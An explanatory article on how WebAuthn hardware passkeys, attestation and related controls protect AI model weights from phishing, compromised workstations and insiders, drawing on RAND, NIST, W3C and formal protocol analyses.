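# Hardware passkeys for controlling access to AI model weights: what WebAuthn guarantees and what insider access breaks

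## Model weights, passkeys and three kinds of attacker

WebAuthn (Web Authentication) is a standard for logging in to websites with a cryptographic key instead of a password. Most people know it as passkeys. A passkey can be stored on a phone, a laptop or a small USB device. The website stores only the matching public key, so a thief who copies its database cannot use the copy to log in. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) made WebAuthn Level 3 a Recommendation, its term for a finished standard, on 25 August 2026. Level 1 dates from March 2019 and Level 2 from April 2021, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*.

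WebAuthn was designed for web logins. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the text of the standard, describes an interface for web applications, and its two main use cases are a consumer signing in with a passkey on a personal device and an employee who receives a security key in the post. The same kind of login can be used to control access to the weights of a frontier AI model, but the standard's guarantees carry over only as far as that access resembles a web login, and some of it does not resemble one at all.

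### What there is to steal

A large AI model is stored mostly as a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

Model weights are large enough for their size to matter for security. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, says its V4 Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, or individual numbers. Its download page lists them as a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit values, which take half a byte and one byte each, so the model takes up between 0.8 and 1.6 terabytes. Developers of closed models rarely give figures, but Alan D. Thompson, who tracks model sizes, quotes xAI's chief executive as saying in November 2025 that Grok-5 has 6 trillion parameters. At one byte each, that makes 6 terabytes, which would take a little over 13 hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second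 line and five and a half days at a tenth of that speed. Size therefore helps defenders a little, because they can cap the rate at which data leaves the building and watch for long transfers, but it helps less against someone with physical access and a portable drive.

A stolen password can be changed, but the owner of stolen model weights has no comparable way to recall or disable the copy. A study of how to secure model weights by the research organisation RAND (2024) compared the cost of making a model with the cost of using a stolen one. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word), and the model's architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the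 weights. By RAND's count, the weights of a model among the best of its day had already got out once, or twice on a looser reading.

The harm from theft is also more than financial. A developer that serves its model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this when a thief runs a private copy. Lisa Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, pointed out that whoever holds stolen weights can also remove the safety training the developer added before release.

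A lab uses its model weights all day, so it can't just lock them away. Training jobs write new versions. Inference servers, which produce the model's answers, keep a copy loaded for as long as the model is in service. Evaluation jobs load the weights to run tests, and interpretability researchers study them to learn what happens inside the model. Administrators of the storage and computing clusters can often reach the files because they keep the machines running. RAND sorted these uses into five environments, including on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model on its own machines. Thiergart noted in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, though she expected labs to phase this out.

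Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with this access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

### Keys, logins and sessions

A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The holder of the private key uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the public key can check that a signature fits its message, but cannot feasibly work out the private key or forge a signature without it. To test whether someone holds the private key, a server generates a new random number and asks for a signature on it. A valid signature shows that someone used the private key after the server sent the number. An eavesdropper who records the signature cannot reuse it, because the next login will involve a different number.

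WebAuthn involves three parties. The relying party is the server that requests and checks the login; for a lab, this is the service that controls access to the weights. The authenticator is the device or chip that holds the private key and signs. The client, meaning the browser and operating system, carries messages between them. When a user registers, the authenticator creates a new key pair for that relying party alone and sends the public key to the server, which stores it with the user's account. That key pair is the passkey. (In W3C's glossary, the term covers only keys that an authenticator can find without the server first identifying them.) At each later login, the authenticator returns a signed message tied to the website's domain name, and the server checks it against the stored public key.

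The authenticator requires a user action before it signs. A touch shows only that somebody is there, which W3C calls user presence. A PIN or fingerprint also checks who that person is, which W3C calls user verification.

W3C's WebAuthn standard does not require special hardware. An authenticator can be ordinary software, and can even keep the private key on a server. Many consumer passkeys are synced passkeys, which a cloud account copies between a person's devices so that losing a phone does not lock them out. A lab protecting model weights will usually want device-bound passkeys, whose private keys are designed never to leave one authenticator. When a user registers a key, the lab can ask for attestation, a signed statement of what the hardware is.

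All of this applies only to login. People do not want to touch a security key for every page they open or file they read, so after a successful login the server gives the client a session token, typically a cookie, and accepts it in place of a new login until it expires. W3C's sample login ends here, and the server can then set cookies or do whatever else it normally does. The token is an ordinary secret, and in the simplest arrangement, someone who copies it can act as the user from another machine without the passkey. This is why the AI developer Anthropic, in its *Risk Report* of February 2026, lists hardware security keys as one of ten notable controls on its weights, along with others that apply after login. For example, users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations even when the credentials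 are valid.

### RAND's scale of attackers

Whether the ten controls are enough depends on who is attacking. Much of the field now uses the vocabulary of RAND's study, which lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. The list draws on interviews with 32 experts and published accounts of real attacks, and it ranges from guessing passwords to bribing staff to military takeover of the site.

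A passkey most directly addresses one category of attack, the compromise of existing credentials, which includes tricking people into giving up their logins and cracking their passwords. Another category covers ways around the main security system, such as a second copy of the weights on a less secure machine or an older login method that somebody forgot to switch off. Even the strongest login on the main system does not protect that second copy. RAND concludes that extra spending against one category does not make up for gaps in another.

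RAND then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system at each level can probably stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures that first appear there |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Hardware security keys, weights kept on servers only |
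| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Approval by several people, interfaces that make copying harder |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, computing on protected chips that shield data in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

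RAND introduces hardware keys at SL2, quite low on its scale. It excludes insiders from the threat model at that level, though it calls them one of the biggest risks to an SL2 system. RAND adds insiders to the threat model at SL3, where it also introduces the rule that more than one person must approve sensitive access.

The scale is a tool for calibration, not a certificate. RAND's experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. In May 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads a task force working towards SL5, informally estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some well behind. That estimate is now a year and a half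 old.

Anthropic's reports give firmer evidence about one lab. In the February report, the company says it aims to stop most non-state attackers, but it excludes "sophisticated insiders" and state programmes that specifically target it from the scope of its protections. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the company's next report, found the same ten controls and again no cover for sophisticated insiders or for states with novel attack methods. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently has that level of protection. According to the blog, the company expects the problem to get harder, partly because stealing weights becomes comparatively more attractive as developers close off legitimate ways of extracting a model's abilities, for instance by checking customers more strictly.

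### A researcher, a nightly job and three attackers

A hypothetical lab keeps its weights behind a service at https://weights.lab.example. One morning a researcher who studies the model's internals opens that address on a work laptop, plugs in a USB security key, enters a PIN and touches the key. The service checks the signature and issues a session token. For the next few hours the researcher works in an interactive session that reads the weights, and each request carries the token. At 2 a.m. the next day, with nobody there to touch a key, a scheduler starts an evaluation job that loads the same weights on a cluster and runs the model on several thousand test questions.

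Three attackers want the weights.

An outsider sends the researcher a link to a fake login page that looks just like the real one, at an address that differs by a letter or two. This attacker has no access inside the lab and can succeed only if the researcher hands over a password, a one-time code or a signature.

A second outsider controls the researcher's workstation, perhaps through a software flaw or tampered hardware. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device. This attacker doesn't need a fake login page, because the researcher uses the real page and the real security key, and the session token passes through the compromised machine.

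The third attacker is the researcher, acting in bad faith or under pressure. RAND's list of attack vectors includes bribery, extortion and job candidates sent by a hostile intelligence service. The researcher owns the key, knows the PIN and has the lab's permission to open the session. Anthropic would class this person as a sophisticated insider, a term that requires no special skill and covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request time-limited access. This is the person a passkey identifies most reliably, but Anthropic says it cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders.

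The nightly job makes defense harder in all three cases because it has to prove its right to the weights but cannot provide a touch or a fingerprint. If it relies on a password in a configuration file, an attacker may find it easier to steal that password than to target the researcher.

There are four views about what the lab should rely on. One is to make the hardware passkey the gate, so that nobody reaches the weights without a fresh signature from an approved device, and a false login page collects nothing useful. Another is to secure the workstation and the session, because an intruder already on the laptop can wait for the researcher to log in. A third is to require a second person's approval, known as dual authorisation, because if one person can open access alone, bribing that person could be enough to steal the weights. The most drastic is to keep people away from the weights altogether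 by confining the files to a weight enclave, an isolated computing zone that runs researchers' work and returns the results, but never the weights.

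## How a passkey ties a login to one website

The case for requiring a hardware passkey to access model weights assumes that someone at the lab will eventually fall for a fake login page. *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (Berladskyy and Aßmuth, 2026) starts from the Anti-Phishing Working Group's count of 892,494 phishing attacks in the third quarter of 2025. Training makes mistakes rarer, but no lab can count on every researcher to read every web address correctly. With a passkey, the browser and the security key compare the addresses instead, and on the wrong site they produce nothing an attacker can use.

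WebAuthn is one of the two standards that make up FIDO2. The other is the Client to Authenticator Protocol (CTAP), which comes from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group whose members include Microsoft, Google and Apple. CTAP governs the link between the browser and the security key. Berladskyy and Aßmuth quote the project's own description of FIDO2 as "designed from the ground up to protect user privacy and prevent phishing". W3C lists resistance to man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone secretly relays messages between two parties, among the main benefits for a website.

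The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2022), called FIDO "the gold standard" for multifactor login and the only widely available kind that resists phishing. It argued that employees will fall for phishing emails despite all the planning, but that with FIDO "the attack will still fail". In a notice later that month, CISA (2022) urged every organisation to adopt phishing-resistant login. It treated number matching, where the user copies a number from the login screen into a phone app, as a stopgap for those that couldn't do so yet.

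None of these endorsements concerns model weights. Whether they apply there depends on what the browser, the security key and the server check, and on whether researchers reach the weights through a login that involves all three.

### Registering a key

WebAuthn identifies a website in two ways. The origin is the scheme, host and port of a page, for example https://weights.lab.example. The RP ID (relying party identifier) is a bare domain name, and each passkey is permanently tied to one RP ID. By default the RP ID is the host part of the origin, here weights.lab.example. A site may choose a parent domain such as lab.example instead, and other sites under that domain can then use the same passkey.

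When the researcher registers a new security key with the weights service, the messages run as follows:

1. The service generates a random challenge, which should be at least 16 bytes long, and sends it to the browser with the RP ID, an identifier for the researcher's account and a list of acceptable signature algorithms.
2. The browser checks that the page may use that RP ID. It then writes a short text record, the client data, which contains the type of request (webauthn.create), the challenge and the page's origin. It computes the SHA-256 hash of this record, a 32-byte fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character, and passes the hash and the RP ID to the security key.
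3. The researcher touches the key and enters a PIN if the service requires one. The security key generates a new key pair and associates the private half with the RP ID.
4. The security key returns a block of bytes called the authenticator data. It contains a hash of the RP ID, a byte of yes-or-no flags, a counter, an identifier for the new passkey and the new public key. An attestation may come with it.
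5. The service compares the type, challenge, origin, RP ID hash and flags with what it expected. It also makes sure that no account already uses the same passkey identifier, and then stores the public key.

Registration needs more protection than any later login. The W3C's promise that logins resist tampering depends on registration having been secure. An attacker who can alter the registration messages can substitute a different public key, and attestation alone does not prove that the key came from the device in the researcher's hand. A lab can address this by registering keys in person, on a machine it controls.

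### Logging in

A login is shorter. The service sends a new challenge, its RP ID and, usually, a list of the passkeys it will accept for this account. The browser repeats its check of the RP ID and writes new client data, this time with the type webauthn.get. The security key looks for a passkey that belongs to the RP ID, waits for the touch or PIN, and builds authenticator data of 37 bytes: 32 for the hash of the RP ID, one for the flags and four for the counter. It then computes

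signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data))

where ‖ means that one string of bytes follows directly after the other. The browser sends the client data, the authenticator data and the signature back to the service. Together they form the assertion, the signed message that proves the login.

Each part of the signed data helps protect against a particular attack. The challenge stops an attacker from replaying an old login, and the type stops them from passing off a signature made for one purpose as one made for another. The counter should rise with every login, so a value that fails to rise may mean that two copies of the private key are in use. W3C calls this a signal rather than proof, since a malfunction or two logins arriving out of order can have the same effect. The origin and the RP ID hash stop a fake website from using the signature, but all three parties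 must help enforce them.

| Party | What it receives | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | The page's origin and the RP ID the page asks for | The RP ID must be the page's own host or a parent domain of it |
| Security key | The RP ID and a hash of the client data | Only a passkey registered for exactly that RP ID may sign |
| Weights service | The client data, authenticator data and signature | The origin, RP ID hash and challenge must be the expected ones, and the signature must fit |

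The security key receives the origin only in hashed form and cannot recover the text, so it relies on the browser to report the right RP ID. This reliance is reasonable when the attacker controls a website, but it fails when the attacker controls the researcher's computer.

### A relayed login

Suppose the outsider hosts the fake login page at https://weights.1ab.example, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. The researcher follows a link to it and doesn't notice the swapped character. Meanwhile, the outsider's server starts a login at the genuine service in the researcher's name and receives a challenge. To complete the login, the outsider needs the researcher's signature on that challenge.

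If the fake page requests a signature under the lab's RP ID, weights.lab.example, the browser returns a security error because that ID is neither the page's own host nor a parent domain of it. The request never reaches the security key. If the page uses its own RP ID, weights.1ab.example, the browser passes the request to the security key, which returns an error because it has no passkey for that ID. The attacker could persuade the researcher to register a new passkey on the fake site, but the lab's service has no record of that passkey's public key and would reject the signature.

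The attack would fail even if a faulty security key ignored the RP ID. The browser has written the fake site's origin into the client data, so the service would reject the login. The attacker can't correct the origin in transit, because any change to the client data changes its hash, and the signature would no longer match. The attack would have succeeded against a six-digit code from a phone app, because the code doesn't record which website the researcher typed it into.

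To make a relay succeed, Berladskyy and Aßmuth had to redirect the victim's traffic by falsifying the translation of domain names into network addresses, and add their own certificate authority to the victim's browser so that it would trust the impostor site. The browser then treated the impostor as the real site, and the signature was valid. But adding the certificate authority requires malware or physical access to the victim's computer. They concluded that the claim of phishing resistance "largely holds true".

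### Reading an example login

W3C publishes worked examples, called test vectors, so that developers can check their software. One of them contains a complete login to the site https://example.org. Its client data decodes to this:

`{"type":"webauthn.get","challenge":"OcDnUhQXulTUPo3JUXT0I97pvzzYBP9tZchXyav01Ag","origin":"https://example.org","crossOrigin":false}`

The challenge is 32 bytes in a text encoding. The last field shows that the login did not take place in a frame embedded in another site's page. The authenticator data is 37 bytes long:

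| Bytes | Value in hexadecimal | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 32 | bfabc374…52b2e4b5 | SHA-256 hash of the RP ID, example.org |
| 33 | 19 | Flags |
| 34 to 37 | 00000000 | Counter |

The security key signed these 37 bytes followed by the 32-byte hash of the client data, 69 bytes in all. The counter is zero, the value authenticators without a counter always report, so it can't be used to detect a cloned key.

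The flags byte is hexadecimal 19, or 25 in decimal, which is the sum of three flags: user present (1), backup-eligible (8) and backed up (16). The user verification flag (4) is not set, so somebody touched the authenticator, but it did not check a PIN or fingerprint. The backup-eligible and backed-up flags mark a synced passkey.

This login is valid, and a website with default settings would accept it, because WebAuthn's default for user verification is "preferred", which allows logins without a PIN. A service that guards model weights should refuse this login, because anyone who picked up the device could have produced it and the private key could leave the device.

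A service that wants a stricter policy sets user verification to "required" and also checks the flag in every assertion itself. It needs both because the request passes through the browser unsigned, while the authenticator signs the flag in its reply. At registration, the service can also reject any passkey eligible for backup, since that eligibility never changes. The registration in the same test vector already has both backup flags set, so a strict service would have rejected this passkey before its first login.

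### What the formal proofs cover

Cryptographers have tried to prove that FIDO2 does what its designers intended. iTnews' *Researchers identify FIDO2 protocol vulnerabilities* reports that Manuel Barbosa and three colleagues analyzed the two halves of FIDO2 separately and then together.

A security proof of WebAuthn shows that whenever a server accepts a login, the same authenticator that registered the passkey took part in that login. The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures or find two inputs with the same hash, and that the authenticator is tamper-proof. This is a strong result about devices, but it doesn't establish whether the person who touched the device understood what the login was for.

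The researchers found more problems with CTAP2, the version of CTAP then in use. A simple security key has no keypad, so the user types the PIN on the computer, and the browser has to pass it to the key in a protected form. The browser and the key protect it with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive a shared secret over a line that others can read. In CTAP2 neither side proves its identity during the exchange, so an attacker positioned between them can run one exchange with the browser and another with the key, and decrypt everything that passes.

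The attacker gets the PIN this way, along with the pinToken, a secret that the security key sends to the browser after the user enters the right PIN and that the browser uses to authorise later commands. The key generates one pinToken each time it powers up and shares it with every client, so one compromised client weakens the protection of the rest. The researchers told iTnews that malware with the token could in principle open a session on the user's behalf, although WebAuthn still requires a touch at every login.

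They guessed that FIDO's designers had considered active attacks on this short link very unlikely, and said that FIDO "seems to assume that the user's machine is malware free". They thought this assumption made sense, because it is hard to guarantee anything on a machine that an attacker controls. As a fix, they proposed a different exchange that uses the PIN itself to authenticate both sides.

*A Formal Analysis of the FIDO2 Protocols* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2022) modelled both halves as one system using ProVerif, a program that automatically searches for attacks on a protocol. The paper's tool first let the attacker compromise everything in the model, then added restrictions until each security goal held. It generated 78,336 test cases across 32 variants of registration and login.

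In the analysis, login authentication held unless the attacker had malicious client software that could talk to both the user's authenticator and the server. Such an attacker can start a login on another machine, send its challenge to malware on the victim's computer, and have the victim's genuine key sign it. Registration was easier to attack. It failed if the attacker controlled either a malicious client that could reach the server or a malicious authenticator that could reach the user's client. An attacker with a security key of the same model as the victim's can then attach that key to the victim's account without the victim noticing, which is another reason to register keys under supervision. Some security goals held under all conditions, including that a data leak at one website does not endanger the same user's logins at another.

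These results slightly overstate the security of present-day logins. In Guan and colleagues' model, the server also checks an identifier of the encrypted connection, using a feature called Token Binding that W3C no longer expects anyone to use.

*A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* (2023) summarises an earlier proof that covered attackers on the network and another analysis that found FIDO2 was not provably secure against malware. *CTRAPS* (2024) described two kinds of attack on CTAP that the formal analyses had missed. In client impersonation, an attacker's software poses as the legitimate client. In API confusion, the attacker exploits mix-ups between the commands that an authenticator accepts. Both attacks work regardless of the cryptography inside the key, so stronger algorithms would not help. *CTRAPS* calls for a fix in the CTAP standard instead of in an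 optional extension.

Together, the proofs give good reason to trust a passkey against an attacker who controls the network and any number of fake websites, but they give a lab much less assurance about the connection between the laptop and the security key.

### Other pages on the lab's domain

An attacker who has not compromised the laptop can still look for a page that the browser accepts as genuine. The number of such pages depends on the RP ID.

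Choosing lab.example is convenient because one passkey then works on every internal site, but it also lets every internal site request a signature from that passkey. If an attacker runs a script on wiki.lab.example, the script can request a signature on a challenge that the attacker obtained from the weights service. The browser accepts the request because lab.example is a parent domain of wiki.lab.example, and the security key finds a matching passkey. A researcher who thinks they are logging in to the wiki touches the key, which signs the challenge.

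Only the service's own check can still stop the attacker. The client data contains https://wiki.lab.example, so the service will refuse the login if it accepts only https://weights.lab.example, but will let the attacker in if it accepts any address ending in lab.example. W3C permits either method but warns that malicious code on any origin within a passkey's scope could "invalidate any and all security guarantees WebAuthn may provide".

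A lab can close most of this gap by choosing weights.lab.example as the RP ID, comparing origins character by character, and creating no subdomains under that name, since they would fall within its scope. The exact comparison also covers ports, which are not part of the RP ID. The service should reject logins from embedded frames. A script on the login page would still pass every check, so that page should contain no third-party code, and nothing else should run on its host. The lab has to choose the RP ID before it hands out keys, because changing it later would require everyone to register again.

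WebAuthn Level 3 lets companies with several domains, such as example.com and example.co.uk, use one passkey across them. With Related Origin Requests, the owner of an RP ID publishes a list of other origins at a fixed address on its domain. When a page asks for an RP ID that doesn't match its own address, a browser that supports the feature downloads the list and allows the request if the page's origin is on it. Browsers with the feature must support at least five distinct names, and Safari has done so since September 2024, according to PPC Land.

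This makes an ordinary file a security control for the weights service. Anyone who can write to that address can add a fake site to the list, and the browser will then offer the researcher's passkey there. W3C recommends that the browser show both names in its prompt, but the researcher then has to read an address carefully again. The service's exact check of the origin would still stop the login, unless the service builds its own list of permitted origins from the same file. A lab with one weights service doesn't need the feature, so it can leave the list unpublished and set an alarm in case one appears.

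### Logins that go around the passkey

Most websites that offer passkeys still accept passwords. An attacker can put up a fake page that hides the passkey option, or shows an error when the user chooses it, and then asks for the password. Berladskyy and Aßmuth call this passkey reduction and rate it as easy. They also write that none of the attacks they describe can exploit FIDO2 remotely without first compromising the victim's system. Passkey reduction is consistent with that claim because it targets the password login rather than FIDO2.

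If an account accepts a password alone, an attacker who steals the password can log in and register their own passkey, which keeps working after the victim changes the password. Attackers may be able to find the weakest accounts in advance, because some services respond to a username with a list of that user's passkeys, or with a password prompt if there are none. W3C warns that this reveals which accounts lack protection.

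The remedy is to have no weaker login for the weights service, even for administrators and people who have lost their keys. The last group is difficult because losing a device-bound passkey means losing access, and a help desk that restores access after a phone call provides a fallback login. W3C advises websites to let users register several passkeys. A lab could issue each researcher two security keys, require one of them to add or replace another, and handle the loss of both in person.

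A user can also log in on a computer by scanning a QR code with a phone that holds the passkey, and the two devices confirm over Bluetooth that they are close together. Berladskyy and Aßmuth describe other researchers' attack on this method. The attacker starts a login at the real site, shows the resulting QR code on a phishing page, and stays within Bluetooth range of the victim. The attack requires no malware, and Berladskyy and Aßmuth rate its difficulty as medium. A lab that accepts only security keys plugged in by USB avoids this attack.

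### Approving someone else's login

Some programs, such as command-line tools on remote servers, have no convenient way to display a login page. Many identity systems therefore offer a device-code login. The program shows a short code and prompts the user to open a web page on another device, enter the code and log in there. The identity system then sends an access token to the program.

An attacker can start this process too. The attacker runs the tool, receives a code and sends it to the researcher with a plausible story, such as that everyone must confirm their access before cluster maintenance. The researcher opens the lab's genuine login page, enters the code and touches the security key. All the checks succeed because the login takes place on the genuine site. The RP ID is correct, the security key has a passkey for it, and the service receives the expected origin. The token then goes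 to the program that requested the code, which is running on the attacker's computer.

WebAuthn cannot detect this, because the assertion doesn't identify the program that will receive the token. Checking the address bar doesn't help either, because the address is correct. AI researchers are attractive targets for this method because they spend much of their time in command-line tools on remote machines, so a request to enter a code may look routine to them.

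The most reliable defense is to switch off device-code logins for anything that leads to the weights. Command-line tools on a laptop can instead open a browser on the same machine and receive the login result there, so a code sent by a stranger can't be used. A lab that has to keep device codes can accept the resulting tokens only from machines and networks it manages. Anthropic's rule about approved network locations would limit this attack in the same way.

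### Security keys over SSH

Many researchers will reach the machines that hold the weights through SSH (Secure Shell), the usual way to open a command line on a remote computer, rather than through a web page. OpenSSH, the most common implementation, has supported FIDO security keys since version 8.2, released in February 2020. The same USB device can hold the private key and require a touch for each login. But SSH logins don't go through a browser, so they have no origin.

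OpenSSH uses a label in place of the RP ID, and by default this label is "ssh:" for every server. The security key therefore can't distinguish the lab's cluster from a machine an attacker has rented, and it will sign for either.

SSH defends against relays differently. Each server has its own host key, and the client and server derive a session identifier from a key exchange that includes the host key. The researcher's security key signs a message containing that identifier. If an attacker relays the login, the connection to the researcher and the connection to the real server have different identifiers, so a signature made for one is invalid on the other. Against a straightforward relay, SSH with a security key is about as strong as WebAuthn.

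The weakness is in how the laptop learns which host key is correct. By default, when SSH connects to an unfamiliar server, it displays a fingerprint of the host key and prompts the user to confirm the connection. Most people type "yes". A fake server can then accept the researcher's login without checking anything and record whatever the researcher types next, including passwords for other systems.

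This gets worse if the researcher has turned on agent forwarding, which lets a remote machine request signatures from the laptop so that the researcher can log in from one server to another. A hostile server can use it to request a signature for a login to the real cluster. The security key blinks, and the researcher touches it because they have just connected to a server and expect to have to touch the key.

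A lab can sign its servers' host keys with an internal certificate authority and configure laptops to reject all others automatically, so researchers don't decide which host keys to trust. It can also disable agent forwarding and route connections through a jump host, which relays the encrypted traffic but can't request signatures. On its servers, the lab can configure OpenSSH to require a PIN as well as a touch and to reject key types that aren't backed by a security key. Without that last restriction, a researcher could add an ordinary key file for convenience, and anyone who copied the file could log in.

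Another option is for the researcher to log in first through a browser, using a passkey at https://weights.lab.example. The service then issues an SSH certificate that expires after a few hours. This restores the origin check when the certificate is issued. But unless the certificate's private key is also stored in the security key, the laptop can open connections without anyone touching the security key until the certificate expires.

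## How attestation shows that a key is held in approved hardware

The weights service can't tell from a login signature where the private key is stored, because a key in a security key's chip and a key in an ordinary file on a laptop produce the same kind of signature. Storage matters because the protection against fake websites depends on nobody copying the private key. An attacker with a copy can write client data with the correct origin, sign it and log in from anywhere. A lab that relies on hardware passkeys therefore needs devices that prevent private keys from being copied. Before it accepts a passkey, it also needs evidence that the private key is in such a device, which attestation provides.

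### What "non-exportable" means

A USB security key is a small computer with its own processor and memory. When the researcher registers it, the processor generates the private key from random numbers and stores it internally. The laptop can send a limited set of commands over USB, such as a request to create a key or sign something, and none of them returns a private key. Malware on the laptop can request signatures while the device is plugged in, but it can't copy the private key.

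The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) generally count a key as exportable unless the device generates, stores and uses it in protected hardware that other software can't read. This hardware must be separate from the computer's main processor, which must not be able to reprogram it to release the key. Both a dedicated security key and a security chip built into a laptop, such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), can meet these requirements.

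The definition mainly concerns software. Someone who holds the device can also open it and probe the chip, or measure the chip's electrical activity while it signs. Many security keys contain a secure element, a simple chip designed to protect its secrets even when an attacker has it. "Non-exportable" describes what the chip's designers intended, but a physical attack may still extract the key.

### Device-bound and synced passkeys

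The cloud account behind a synced passkey has to be able to export the private key, so NIST treats every synced passkey as exportable. If a lab uses synced passkeys, access to its weights depends partly on how an outside company protects and recovers employees' accounts.

Two backup flags in the authenticator data show whether a passkey is device-bound or can be backed up. A device-bound passkey has neither flag set. W3C requires the server to reject a passkey if its flags mark it as backed up but not eligible for backup.

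A server should check the backup-eligible flag as well as the backed-up flag, which only indicates whether a copy of the passkey currently exists. In one of W3C's test vectors, the flags byte at registration is hexadecimal 5d, which means both flags are set. At the next login it is 09, which means that, of the two, only the backup-eligible flag is set. A service that checked only the backed-up flag would accept this login, although the passkey could be copied again later.

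The flags alone don't prove that a key is device-bound, because whatever produces them can set them falsely. For software testing, W3C's standard defines commands that create a virtual authenticator, load a chosen private key into it and set its backup flags to any value. An employee who wanted the convenience of a software passkey could use similar tools to register one whose flags mark it as device-bound.

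### NIST's highest level of assurance

NIST grades logins at three authentication assurance levels. The highest, AAL3, is a reasonable minimum for people who can reach model weights. It requires:

- a private key that is non-exportable, which rules out synced passkeys
- resistance to phishing without relying on the user's vigilance
- two factors, such as possession of the device and a PIN or fingerprint
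- a deliberate act by the user at each login, such as a touch
- cryptographic hardware validated under FIPS 140, a US government standard, at Level 1 or higher
- a new login at least every 12 hours, and preferably after 15 minutes without activity

A security key that follows NIST's PIN rules is of little use to a thief who doesn't know the PIN. The PIN must have at least four characters and should have six, and the device must lock after no more than ten wrong attempts in a row. A thief has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a random six-digit PIN in ten attempts, and a 1 in 1,000 chance with a random four-digit PIN.

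WebAuthn meets the phishing requirement by tying each key to a domain name. NIST considers it more secure to have the signature cover an identifier of the encrypted connection. US government smart cards use this second method, which resists phishing even if an impostor has been issued a certificate for the website. Both methods qualify for AAL3.

AAL3 doesn't strictly require attestation. NIST recommends that federal agencies use attestation for their own staff and contractors, but an organisation may also identify a device from its records of what it issued. This makes sense if every registration is supervised. If employees can register keys from their desks, the lab's purchase records show which keys it bought but not which ones employees registered.

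### From the factory to the registration page

Attestation begins before the researcher receives the device:

1. The manufacturer installs an attestation private key in each security key, along with a certificate for the matching public key. This key signs statements about new passkeys and plays no part in ordinary logins. In the common arrangement, which W3C calls basic attestation, devices of the same model or batch share one attestation key.
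2. An issuing authority run by or for the manufacturer signs that certificate, and a root authority signs the issuing authority's own certificate. W3C recommends these three tiers, with a separate issuing authority for each model, so that a problem with one model can be isolated.
3. At registration, the weights service requests attestation. The security key creates a new passkey and puts its public key into the authenticator data, together with the AAGUID, a 16-byte number that identifies the model.
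4. The security key signs this data with the attestation key. In the usual format,

   attestation signature = Sign(attestation private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data))

As at login, the challenge in the client data prevents replay.
5. The service checks the signature against the certificate, and the certificate against a root it already trusts. If the certificate contains an AAGUID, it must match the one in the authenticator data.
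6. The service looks up the AAGUID in its list of approved models.

For the last two steps, a server can look up the AAGUID in the FIDO Metadata Service, a database run by the FIDO Alliance, to find the manufacturer's root certificates and the properties of the authenticator model. Any program can copy the 16 bytes of an AAGUID, so the server should trust it only after verifying the attestation signature and the certificate chain.

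The security key chooses the type of attestation, and the service can only express a preference. Some authenticators return no attestation. Others return self attestation, in which the authenticator signs the statement with the new passkey's own private key. A check that only verifies the signature will accept this, but the signature contains no evidence about the hardware. The W3C specification lets a website register such a passkey if its policy allows, but a service that controls access to model weights should reject it.

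### What a certificate says about the hardware

Attestation identifies the model, but the lab still has to decide whether the model is good enough. The FIDO Alliance certifies authenticators at six levels:

| Level | Attacks it should withstand | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Ordinary applications, if the rest of the device is genuine | FIDO staff review documents |
| L1+ | Temporary takeover of the operating system | Accredited laboratory, with penetration tests |
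| L2 | Permanent takeover of the operating system | Accredited laboratory reviews design documents |
| L2+ | As L2, plus takeover of the hypervisor, the software layer beneath the operating system | Accredited laboratory, with penetration tests |
| L3 | Physical access without invasive methods, such as measuring the chip's emissions | Accredited laboratory, with penetration tests |
| L3+ | Invasive physical attacks, such as tampering with the chip | Accredited laboratory, with penetration tests |

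Software-only authenticators can qualify for L1, so an AI lab can infer very little from "FIDO certified" alone. L2 addresses malware on the laptop, but defending against an attacker who borrows the security key for an evening requires L3 or L3+. These two levels draw on outside schemes, chiefly Common Criteria, an international system under which accredited laboratories evaluate security products.

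### What the lab knows after registration

When every check succeeds, the lab knows that someone used an attestation key issued for an approved model to sign a statement containing this public key. If the manufacturer has kept its attestation keys safe and the hardware works as designed, the matching private key was created inside a device of that model.

The lab can't tell from the attestation who was holding the device. Entering the correct PIN shows only that the person knew it, and whoever sets up a new key chooses its PIN. The lab also learns nothing about the laptop, since a compromised computer can pass on a genuine attestation.

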